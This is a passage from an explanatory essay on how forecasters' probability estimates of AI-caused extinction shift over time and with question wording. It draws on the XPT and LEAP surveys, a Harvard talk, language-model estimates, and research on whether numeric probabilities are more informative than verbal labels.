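Carlsmith thinks people break this rule because their gut feelings don't respond to descriptions of distant events. Before seeing the model, the person might put the chance of doom at only 20% if it turns out to be frightening, then jump to 50% when she sees that it is. She could lose money this way. Suppose she has a ticket that pays $100 if doom comes. Today she would agree to sell it for $30 if the model is frightening, because she expects it to be worth $20 to her in that case. When the frightening model arrives, she values the ticket at $50 but has to sell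 it for $30.

He caught himself making a similar mistake. In April 2023 he read a paper about 25 AI characters living in a simulated town and felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation, even though a year earlier he would have been very confident that somebody would build such a town.

People need not always adopt the fears they expect to have later. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once she is on the plane, but she has no reason to raise it beforehand. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self on AI because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgement call.

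The rule also limits how likely a person can consider a large change in her own estimate. If she is consistent and her estimate is 1%, she can give at most a 50% chance that it will ever reach 2%. If she gave 60%, then even if her estimate fell to zero in every other case, her expected later estimate would be 0.6 × 2%, or 1.2%, which is above her current 1%. By the same reasoning, she should be at least 90% sure that she will never reach 10%. The same limit applies in reverse to people who are nearly certain of doom, so someone at 99.99% can give at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

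Small, predictable increases are still possible. In an example Carlsmith credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace, a person in a boat is 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and thinks one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her. If there is no waterfall, she will see a sign saying so after one mile. She puts her chance of dying at 8%, and expects to raise it to 10% when no sign appears. The missing sign would not explain a jump from 8% to 50%. Similarly, someone who thinks powerful AI is likely this century, but probably harmless, could expect to become slightly more worried.

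Carlsmith didn't want anyone to keep a bad estimate just to stay consistent with an earlier one. In his example, a person pestered for the probability that the next president will be a potato says one in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. A consistent person should have been almost certain never to make such a change. But she never had a belief that precise, so it would be silly to conclude that she had received astonishing evidence about potatoes.

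### Measuring movement against certainty

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned the rule about averages into a test that doesn't require knowing the outcome, which makes it unusually suitable for forecasts about the long-run future. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a person's probability. They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%, and zero when *p* is 0 or 1. For a consistent person, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

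The proof starts with a single step, from today's probability *p* to tomorrow's probability *q*. Since *q* equals *p* on average, the expected value of (*q* − *p*)² is the expected value of *q*² minus *p*². The expected fall in uncertainty is *p* − *p*² minus the expected value of *q* − *q*², which simplifies to the same quantity because *p* and the average *q* cancel. Adding up the steps gives the result for a whole sequence.

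A coin toss is an easy check. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.5 moves to 0 or 1 on seeing the coin, so the movement, measured as the squared change, is 0.5², or 0.25. Her uncertainty also falls by 0.25.

Now take Christiano's three possible answers, in the order 50%, 66%, 33%. The movement is

0.16² + 0.33² = 0.0256 + 0.1089 = 0.1345.

His uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.33 × 0.67, or 0.2211, a reduction of only 0.0289. He would have moved more than four times as much as that reduction accounts for. Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so a consistent person who starts at 50% has an expected lifetime movement of at most 0.25. He would have moved more than half that much in these three days.

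Still, a single sequence of estimates doesn't prove that someone is inconsistent, because the equality holds only on average. A consistent person could receive strong evidence for doom one day and stronger evidence against it the next. Carlsmith's revision from 5% to 10% looks even odder on this measure, because it increased his uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), from 0.0475 to 0.09. But among consistent people who start at 5%, such cases are balanced by others whose estimates fall towards zero.

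If movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty across many questions, people are overreacting to evidence or adding noise. If it falls short, they are becoming more certain than their small changes justify. The questions need to be fairly unrelated, because one surprising AI model could push a thousand estimates of AI risk in the same direction, which would be closer to one observation than a thousand. The test also can't detect someone who stubbornly says 10% every day for no good reason, because their estimates show no movement and no reduction in uncertainty.

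Repeated swings are harder to justify than a single one. If a consistent person's estimate is 33%, they can give at most a 50% chance that it will ever reach 66%, and from there at most about a 51% chance that it will ever return to 33%. The chance of making this round trip five times is at most about one in a thousand. If Christiano expected his answers to keep swinging like this, most of the swings would have to be noise.

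### Four months of argument

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts and argued about them in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the tournament's four stages, which were designed to reward participants for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made others' forecasts more accurate.

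The questions distinguished extinction from a catastrophe, which Karger defines in Rodriguez and Harris's interview as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The median estimates for 2100 were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

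The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise report that neither side materially moved the other. Neither group could cite better short-run judgement to settle the disagreement, because the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that the two were about equally accurate on questions that had resolved.

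Participants who discussed the announcement blamed the format for some of this. They argued in written comments, and one of them often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. Their dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Another participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. If they are right, the tournament shows how little people change their estimates when they barely talk to each other, and live conversation might change them more.

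People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. If all three estimates reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is, an argument about AI alone won't shift them much. A commenter suggested that personality might explain the gap in estimates and proposed testing the participants for openness and neuroticism.

The Forecasting Research Institute's later project with 22 people who disagreed about AI also left a wide gap between the two sides' estimates. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* puts their probabilities of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and 0.12%, which differ by a factor of more than 150 and are close to the figures Karger gave.

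Discussion can help when people disagree because they have misread the question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own, partly so that misunderstood definitions would not be mistaken for real disagreement. The definitions mattered a great deal, because a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough for harm to count as catastrophic. The experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years.

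### The same panel nine months later

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute sends the panel new questions about every month and plans to repeat some of them, which can show how people's estimates change with time and news.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half the variation in experts' forecasts came from uncertainty within each expert's own forecast and half from disagreement between experts. The experts therefore have plenty of room to change their minds. New facts should gradually reduce each expert's own uncertainty, but the tournament gives little reason to expect the disagreement to shrink as quickly.

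The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who were surveyed in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, including 264 experts and superforecasters. The first repeated question was about AI's overall effect on society by 2040. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of a scale on which credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but hardly changed among the public.

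Individual answers changed more than the averages did. About 74% of panelists stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by that much. All had lived through the same nine months of AI progress, but those who lowered their forecasts may have expected even faster progress or noticed different obstacles. Some panelists may have given a different answer by chance. The institute could estimate this noise by asking some of them the same question twice within a week, when there would be little news in between.

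In the panel's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. They gave estimates with no assumption about AI progress, and also for scenarios in which AI develops slowly or rapidly by 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. The scenario figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the unconditional ones from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

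| Median expert estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates imply how the experts should change their minds later. Someone who holds all three median views for 2100 should raise her estimate from 5% to 10% if she learns that progress has been rapid. If she jumps to 40%, she has either learned something else or discovered that she didn't believe her conditional estimate. This is the mistake Carlsmith made about the frightening AI model, except that her earlier estimate is on record. The medians can come from different people, so researchers would have to check each panelist's own answers.

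### One evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares measured a much faster change. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about the danger of superintelligence. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 estimated both before and after how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded.

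The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and the other 54 chose the same probability range as before. People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
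| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this if the evening changed minds mainly through arguments that were new to some listeners. All the groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' estimates weren't just moving towards everyone else's. The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people.

It is less clear whether the listeners were right to change their estimates. Soares was the main speaker and a co-author of the study, and everyone knew from the title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which way he would argue. A consistent listener would allow for that in advance, and would become more worried only if his case was stronger than she had expected, and less worried if it was weaker. The audience may have found his case surprisingly strong, or may have failed to allow for his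 being an advocate.

The large number of upward moves doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because all 89 people heard the same talk. Some may also have felt pressure to give a higher number, although the survey was anonymous. Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, but a good speaker can make people more confident whether or not the speaker is right. A third survey a month later would have shown whether the change lasted.

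### Asking 241 language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times and control how long it reasons before answering, which is hard to do with people. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question's wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers and did not include the Harvard survey's assumption about unimpeded companies.

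The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question had a median of 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 0% and 70%.

More reasoning barely changed the models' best guesses, but it raised the upper end of the range in which they were 90% confident the probability lay. Compared with medium reasoning, this upper bound was 1.5 percentage points lower with no reasoning and 2.7 points higher with maximum reasoning. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. In Kauk's statistical model, a typical estimate is 7% for the cheapest models and about 13% for the most expensive.

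A single answer was quite noisy. Kauk put every question five times and found a reliability of 0.54 for one run. This means that about 54% of the variance in single answers came from lasting differences between models and their settings, and 46% from differences between runs. Averaging five runs divides the second part by five, so the reliability becomes

0.54 / (0.54 + 0.46/5) = 0.85,

which is what the study found. Reliability only measures whether a model would give a similar answer again. A model that had memorised a wrong number would be perfectly reliable.

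Kauk concludes that the models' 241 similar answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, so their agreement is not strong evidence for 10%. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include published surveys about this question, and developers train them in similar ways. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

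Shared errors quickly reduce the value of a large sample. If, for example, the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, the average of *n* models would be as informative as the average of *n*/(1 + 0.5(*n* − 1)) independent ones, which is about two for 241 models. Newer models agree with one another more closely than older ones do. This could be because they are converging on a well-founded estimate or because they share more training data.

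A different question produced less agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a dashboard on which four leading models estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. In September 2026 their median was 6% by 2050, three times the LEAP experts' figure, and the individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Because the dashboard updates regularly, it could eventually supply many sequences of forecasts for Augenblick and Rabin's test. Researchers would have to exclude changes that occur when a new model replaces an old one, since these aren't revisions by a single forecaster.

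### Averaging a person's own guesses

People can reduce the noise in their estimates by answering more than once and averaging the answers. The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in 2008 with factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They asked participants, without warning, to guess again either immediately or three weeks later. In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone.

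An immediate second guess gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and a second guess three weeks later gave about a third, presumably because people had forgotten their first answer and were less likely to repeat its errors. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig found in 2009 that people could also gain more from a second guess if they first assumed their original answer was wrong and thought about why.

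*Opinion Fuzzing* reports that 76% of the prize winners in a late-2024 forecasting contest for AI systems put each question to a model repeatedly and took the mean or median of the answers. The top performer collected eight answers from two models, dropped the two most extreme and averaged the other six.

Grace proposed that people's worry about AI varies because they can keep only some of the evidence in mind at once. A person might remember on one day how quickly AI is improving, and on another how many things would have to go wrong for it to take over. If so, averaging that person's estimates over several weeks could draw on more of what they know, as well as cancel random errors.

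The average of Christiano's 50%, 66% and 33% is almost exactly 50%. If his daily answers varied independently around a fixed belief with a standard deviation of 16 points, the average of nine of them would have a standard deviation of about 5 points. But averaging removes only errors that differ from one answer to the next. If Carlsmith had recorded his estimate every day for a month in 2021 without comparing it with his 65%, he might well have got 5% every time.

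## How the wording of a question changes the number

Averaging a person's answers can't remove an error that comes from how the question is asked. In one survey, asking about human extinction in a different way lowered the median estimate by a factor of 750,000.

### Percentages and odds

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the same risks. Their median estimates, given as percentages, fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger said in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered whether the institute had learned anything by recruiting specialists.

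The institute then went back to people from the same sample and showed them ten events with known probabilities. A coin landing tails was 1 in 2, dying from lightning was 1 in 300,000, and a random newborn becoming US president was 1 in 10 million. This time, people had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after examples | Reduction |
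|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

With a world population of 8.2 billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 410 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-15-million chance means about 550. A government could reasonably spend a great deal to prevent the first and very little to prevent the second.

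The institute changed two things at once, so it is unclear which one mattered. People mostly see percentages in settings such as elections, where the chances run from about 5% to 95%, and they see long odds in lotteries. The format alone might affect how large an answer they give. The examples also gave people possible answers. When the institute repeated the exercise without the rarest events, several people picked the lowest probability still on the list. Karger couldn't tell whether they were bad at judging small probabilities or just wanted to say that the risk was very low, in which case the exact number means little.

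Participants in an online discussion of the result suggested ways to separate the two causes. Researchers could give the probabilities of the same rare events as percentages, such as about 0.0003% for lightning, or keep the odds format and use only common events, such as rolling a six on a die (1 in 6).

The lower answers aren't necessarily better. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. She could reason that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, but nobody has a similar comparison for extinction by AI.

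### Would experts do the same?

An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic agreed but said a smaller effect could still be huge, and imagined superforecasters' estimates falling by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000.

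With those reductions, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI would become about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000. The two groups would nearly agree, which would mean that the gap between them came largely from the percentage format. This is hypothetical. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the second format on either group.

The result also gives less reason to doubt estimates in the middle of the range. Someone who gives AI takeover a 22% chance may be wrong, but probably didn't choose that number because the form made it hard to enter very small probabilities, such as one in a million.

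### Tasks, occupations and dates

Kauk took the question about extinction from a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and her colleagues published in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The median date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

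If an occupation is just a collection of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes the later date partly to the time companies need to adopt new technology, but Grace and colleagues had told both groups to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption. A better explanation may be that the occupations group first answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which could have reminded them of obstacles. People can also reasonably doubt that a job is only a collection of tasks, in which case the answers need not conflict.

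Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the question. Some researchers named the year by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% or 90%, while others gave the chance for particular dates. Those who gave chances for particular dates tended to make later forecasts. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The median date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That comparison is fair because both surveys used the same wording, but a change in wording could produce a shift that large even if nobody changed their mind.

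*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) used the same two forms to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults, surveyed in May 2024, when an AI system would have experiences such as seeing or feeling pain. Among researchers who gave probabilities, the median chance of such a system existing by 2100 was 70%. Among those who gave years, the median year for a 90% chance was 2100. The public's answers were further apart, with a 60% chance by 2100 from those who gave probabilities and a 90% chance by 2075 from those who gave years.

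When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the forms in the median forecast, although these answers seem to show a large effect. The difference at 90% may have arisen because people who had to name a year couldn't answer "never". In a separate question, the public's median estimate of the chance that AI will never have such experiences was 25%. Someone who believes that can't think the chance will reach 90% by any year, so any year they enter misstates their view.

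### Splitting an outcome into parts

Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked a different group about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely.

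The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation for results like this in 1994. Under their "support theory", people judge descriptions of events, and a more detailed description can bring to mind evidence they would otherwise overlook. If *s*(A) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for A, and *s*(B) the strength for the alternative, the judged probability of A is

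*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

Suppose a person gives "AI takeover" a strength of 1 and "no takeover" a strength of 4, and so judges the probability of takeover to be 1/5, or 20%. If the question instead replaces "AI takeover" with three kinds of takeover whose strengths add up to 1.5, the judged probability rises to 1.5/5.5, or 27%, although the event is the same.

In one experiment, students estimated on average a 32% chance that a random death in the United States had an unnatural cause. When other students judged accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately, their estimates added up to 53%. The true figure was about 8%, so splitting the category made the estimate less accurate. Splitting natural causes raised the estimate from 58% to 73%, closer to the true 92%. Splitting a category therefore raises its total estimate, whether or not the original estimate was too low.

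People who list many ways AI could destroy humanity tend to overstate the danger compared with people who consider the question as a whole. Listing many ways to survive tends to make people understate it. The forum author who considered eleven reasons humanity might survive AI could therefore have overestimated the chance of survival before making any adjustments.

### Seven boxes and equal shares

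When probabilities have to add up to 100%, the list of categories also affects the answers. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people's answers lean towards an equal share for each category. They suggested that people start from equal shares and then don't adjust far enough towards what they believe. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even experts in decision analysis showed it.

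A simple version of their idea, for *n* categories, is

stated probability = *w* × 1/*n* + (1 − *w*) × belief,

where *w* is the weight on equal shares. With Soares's seven outcomes, each equal share is about 14%. Suppose someone who believes there is a 5% chance of a future worse than an empty universe puts a weight of 20% on equal shares. Their stated probability then depends on how many grades of dystopia the list contains.

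| List of outcomes | Equal share for all dystopias | Stated probability of dystopia |
|---|---|---|
| Six outcomes, one of them dystopian | 17% | 7.3% |
| Seven outcomes, two of them dystopian | 29% | 9.7% |
| Ten outcomes, five of them dystopian | 50% | 14% |

Whoever designs the list can nearly double the answer without mentioning any new fact about AI.

Soares's figures show little sign of this. Under misaligned AI, he gave five of the seven outcomes less than 0.5% each. The formula gives every outcome at least *w*/7, so his *w* must have been below 3.5%. But the bias might act on ratios instead. Tiny probabilities would then stay small, and this test would miss the bias. For example, if the bias shrank his log-odds by a third, a belief of 27 to 1 in a largely unconscious universe would become the 9 to 1 he published.

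Readers who accepted Soares's invitation to fill in the table were more likely than he was to lean towards equal shares, since few had thought about the outcomes for as long. A reader who writes 10% or 15% in most of the seven boxes may have concluded that the outcomes are about equally likely, or may have no view and be dividing the total roughly evenly. A shorter list that merges some of the outcomes would help to distinguish the two, because a reader with a considered view should give each merged category the same total as before.

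### Predicting other people's answers

In its first report on LEAP, in November 2025, the institute said the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But it had asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three descriptions (slow, moderate and rapid progress) as the best match, not how likely each was.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* notes the difference while making another complaint. It gives the example that a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning the election. The blogger titotal took up the argument and helped persuade the institute.

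To see how far apart the two figures can be, take a panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect on average is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

The institute scores these answers by squared error, so her best answer is 36%. If it scored them by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. Under the squared-error rule, a panelist who had the same opinion of her colleagues but answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

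Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted answering as if the institute had asked for the probability of rapid progress. Since others may have done the same, nobody can convert the published average back into a probability.

By 2 December the institute had corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger thought the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. The institute had asked experts to predict the panel's vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but it can count the votes and reward accurate predictions. The correction couldn't recover the panelists' own probabilities for the scenario, which many readers wanted. The institute could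 have asked for those first and then for predictions of the vote.

The critic originally objected that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. AI systems have since completed very large software projects, so the slow scenario now looks less ambitious. One of the report's authors replied that the wording "best matching" let the slow scenario cover even slower progress, and that some panelists thought it had already happened. Still, a panelist who expected AI to stall had to choose the same option as one who expected steady improvement. The three descriptions may also have influenced what panelists considered a normal pace.

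### Checks on the question

People who collect estimates can measure each of these effects by randomly assigning respondents to answer in percentages or odds and, separately, to see examples or not. They can also ask the same person for both formats. Someone who answers 1% in one format and 1 in 50,000 in the other can then say which is closer to what they believe. For very small risks, one commenter suggested asking first for a rough range, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and then for a more exact figure.

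Questioners can also check an answer by reversing the question. Someone who names 2050 as the year by which an event has a 50% chance should give about 50% when asked for its chance by 2050. Asking for the chance of survival as well as extinction can reveal that people have misread a question. But it is a poor test of whether splitting an event into parts changes the estimates, because Tversky and Koehler's theory predicts that estimates for a statement and its opposite will add up to 100% even when separate estimates for their parts would not.

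To find splitting effects, questioners need to group the outcomes in different ways. They could give some respondents Soares's seven outcomes and others only three: better than an empty universe, about as good, and worse. If the first group gives the two dystopias a total of 12% and the second gives "worse" 5%, the difference is probably due in large part to the lists.

None of these checks shows which wording gives the most accurate answer. To test accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers, such as the chance of dying in a bicycle accident. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute made better methods for low-probability forecasts one of its five research topics. In 2024 Karger said that early results from an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, with a few hundred people, showed that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. Researchers can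 also compare formats on ordinary forecasts. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares questions that ask for a probability with questions that ask for a quantity at a given probability, using 1,147 people over five surveys.

When two wordings give different numbers, researchers should publish both numbers and the exact questions, because an average alone can hide how far apart the answers were. Here, the same group of people answered 5% to one wording and 1 in 15 million to the other. The ordinary average of those answers is about 2.5%, which comes almost entirely from the first, and their geometric mean is about 1 in 17,000.

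## Whether an unstable number says more than a label

Soares published his numbers because he judged that even an unstable number gives readers more information than "unlikely". Part of that judgement can be proved. Suppose a forecaster settles on 22%, looks up the US intelligence scale and writes "unlikely". A colleague who sees the 22% can look up the word too, and so learn anything they could have learned from the word alone, but a colleague who sees only the word can't work back to the 22%.

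### The information argument

The general rule is called the data-processing inequality. In plain words, nobody can make a message more informative about its source by processing it. If I(belief; number) is the amount of information the number gives about the belief, then

I(belief; label) ≤ I(belief; number),

as long as the writer chooses the label using only the number.

A label can be as informative as a number. If someone only ever answers 10%, 30% or 50%, writing "very unlikely", "unlikely" or "roughly even chance" gives readers the same information. A label can't give more information than the number it is based on, and for the same reason a number can't give more information about the future than the evidence behind it. A numerical estimate of how aliens would use a galaxy may therefore be more informative than a label but still give readers very little information about aliens.

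An unstable belief doesn't help the label, because the label is unstable too. Suppose a person's daily answers vary around a settled belief with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. A writer rounds each answer to the middle of a category 25 points wide, the width of "unlikely" on the American scale. If settled beliefs are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, the rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of 25/√12, or 7.2 points. The two errors are unrelated, so their squares add:

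√(16² + 7.2²) = 17.5.

Readers add a third error if they misjudge what the word means. The last column includes this error, with an assumed standard deviation of 10 points.

| Daily variation | Error of the number | Error of the label, read correctly | Error of the label, misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5 | 8.8 | 13.3 |
| 16 points | 16 | 17.5 | 20.2 |

A number is much better than a label when the belief is fairly steady. When the belief varies a lot, the number is only slightly better, mostly because it avoids the misreading.

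Labels can look steadier than they are. A forecaster whose estimate rises from 25% to 40% still writes "unlikely", while one whose estimate falls from 21% to 19% has to switch to "very unlikely".

### How the argument can fail

The proof doesn't apply to someone who chooses a word without first thinking of a number. Such a person might be more accurate with words than with numbers, and Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found evidence of this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. They asked 208 national security officials and 1,561 people recruited online to judge 35 statements, most of them factual, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. They randomly assigned people to answer with percentages or with one of seven terms from "remote" to "almost certain". Before scoring, they sorted the percentages into the same seven categories, so that percentages got no credit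 for finer detail.

The people who used numbers had worse Brier scores than those who used words, by 14% among the officials and 11% online. Overconfidence seems to have been the cause, since officials' answers were on average 26 points away from 50% when they used numbers and 19 points away when they used words. Someone who is fairly sure may start at 100% and come down only to 95%, whereas someone choosing among words can naturally stop at "very likely".

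The gap came mostly from the weakest participants. It shrank to 5% and 3% without the worst-scoring quarter of each sample, and there was no clear difference among the better half. The size of the gap also depends on what people meant by the words. It was between 4% and 8% when Friedman and colleagues assumed that people kept "remote" and "almost certain" for more extreme chances. They suspect that training would remove much of the problem. For the long-run future, though, nobody knows which forecasters belong in the better half.

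Asking for a number can also distort the belief itself. This may have happened when college graduates' median estimate for human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question changed. The IPCC's label "very unlikely" would have been more stable, but only because it covers everything from 0% to 10%, including both answers. Lists of words may distort answers too, if people tend to spread their choices evenly over the options.

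Readers may also take a rough number as exact. The inequality only covers what an ideal reader could learn. If a reader who puts a risk at 5% hears "50%" and adopts it, she may end up further from the truth than if she had heard "quite possible" and changed her estimate a little.

In a separate experiment, Friedman and colleagues tested whether people are keener to act when they see numbers, as they should be if numbers create an illusion of rigour. Participants read about proposed operations, such as a raid to rescue hostages, with the chances given in words or in percentages. On a seven-point scale, online participants' support for acting was 0.45 points lower with numbers than with words. Among a further 199 students in a military education programme, support was 4.5 with numbers and 5.3 with words, and those who saw numbers were more willing to wait for further information. The main group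 of officials showed no clear difference.

Extra caution isn't always an improvement, since hostages can die during a delay. Everyone in the experiment also read that the analysts' judgements were subjective and relied on incomplete information. The experiment is therefore good evidence about numbers that come with a warning, but weaker evidence about a bare "10%" in a headline.

### Three comparisons

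Christiano's answer to the same question might be 33%, 50% or 66%, depending on the day. The IPCC defines "about as likely as not" as the same range, 33–66%. A reader who knows that his answers vary across that range learns almost nothing more from hearing that today's is 66%.

But one day's answer isn't enough to choose that label. If Christiano says 66% one day, a writer who knows only that number can't rule out that his answers run from 50% to 80%. Someone who picks "about as likely as not" because she has noticed how her answers vary is using several of them. She could instead publish their average, about 50%, or their range, and either would be at least as informative as the label. And on the American scale, the same three answers would be "unlikely", "roughly even chance" and "likely", so the label would vary as much as the number.

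A single numerical estimate is more useful than a label when its day-to-day variation is narrower than the range the label covers. Christiano's 22% for AI takeover might vary between about 12% and 36%. The IPCC's "unlikely" includes probabilities down to zero, so a reader who sees only that word can't tell his view from that of someone who gives takeover one chance in a million.

A number's advantage over a label is larger for small probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts, an eightfold difference. An analyst limited to Directive 203's seven terms would write "almost no chance" for both, and a reader who took the midpoint of that term's range would treat both as 3%.

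The difference between 3% and 0.38% could change a decision. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk of extinction but has downsides 1% as bad as extinction. If the risk is 3%, the safeguard removes 1.5 percentage points and is worth adopting, but if the risk is 0.38%, it removes only 0.19 points and isn't. A reader with only the label would adopt it in both cases.

Ordinary variation probably doesn't explain the gap between the two groups. The eightfold difference is three doublings of the odds, while Christiano's answers vary by about one doubling in each direction. A group's median also varies less than one person's answer. The percentage format could still explain part of the gap. With numbers, researchers can at least ask both groups again in another format and see whether the gap shrinks.

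Soares's estimates for a future run by aliens show that calculating with labels loses precision. He gave 43% to Pretty Good, 22% to Conscious Meh and 27% to Unconscious Meh. On the American scale all three are "unlikely", although the first is about twice as probable as the second and the three total 92%. From the three labels alone, a reader could conclude only that the total is at least 60%.

Labels also make it harder to calculate the mixture behind Soares's row for humans without superintelligence. For Unconscious Meh, the mixture combines chances of 6.8%, 27.2% and 90%, with weights of 20%, 50% and 30%, into about 42%.

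Readers can't multiply "roughly even chance" by "unlikely" directly, but they can use the official range for each label. The three chances become 5–20%, 20–45% and 80–95%. With Soares's exact weights, the total lies between 35% and 55%. If he had given the weights as labels too, with humans keeping control counted as "unlikely", the total could be from about 27% to 58%. That range overlaps three labels, so readers couldn't tell which one fits the result.

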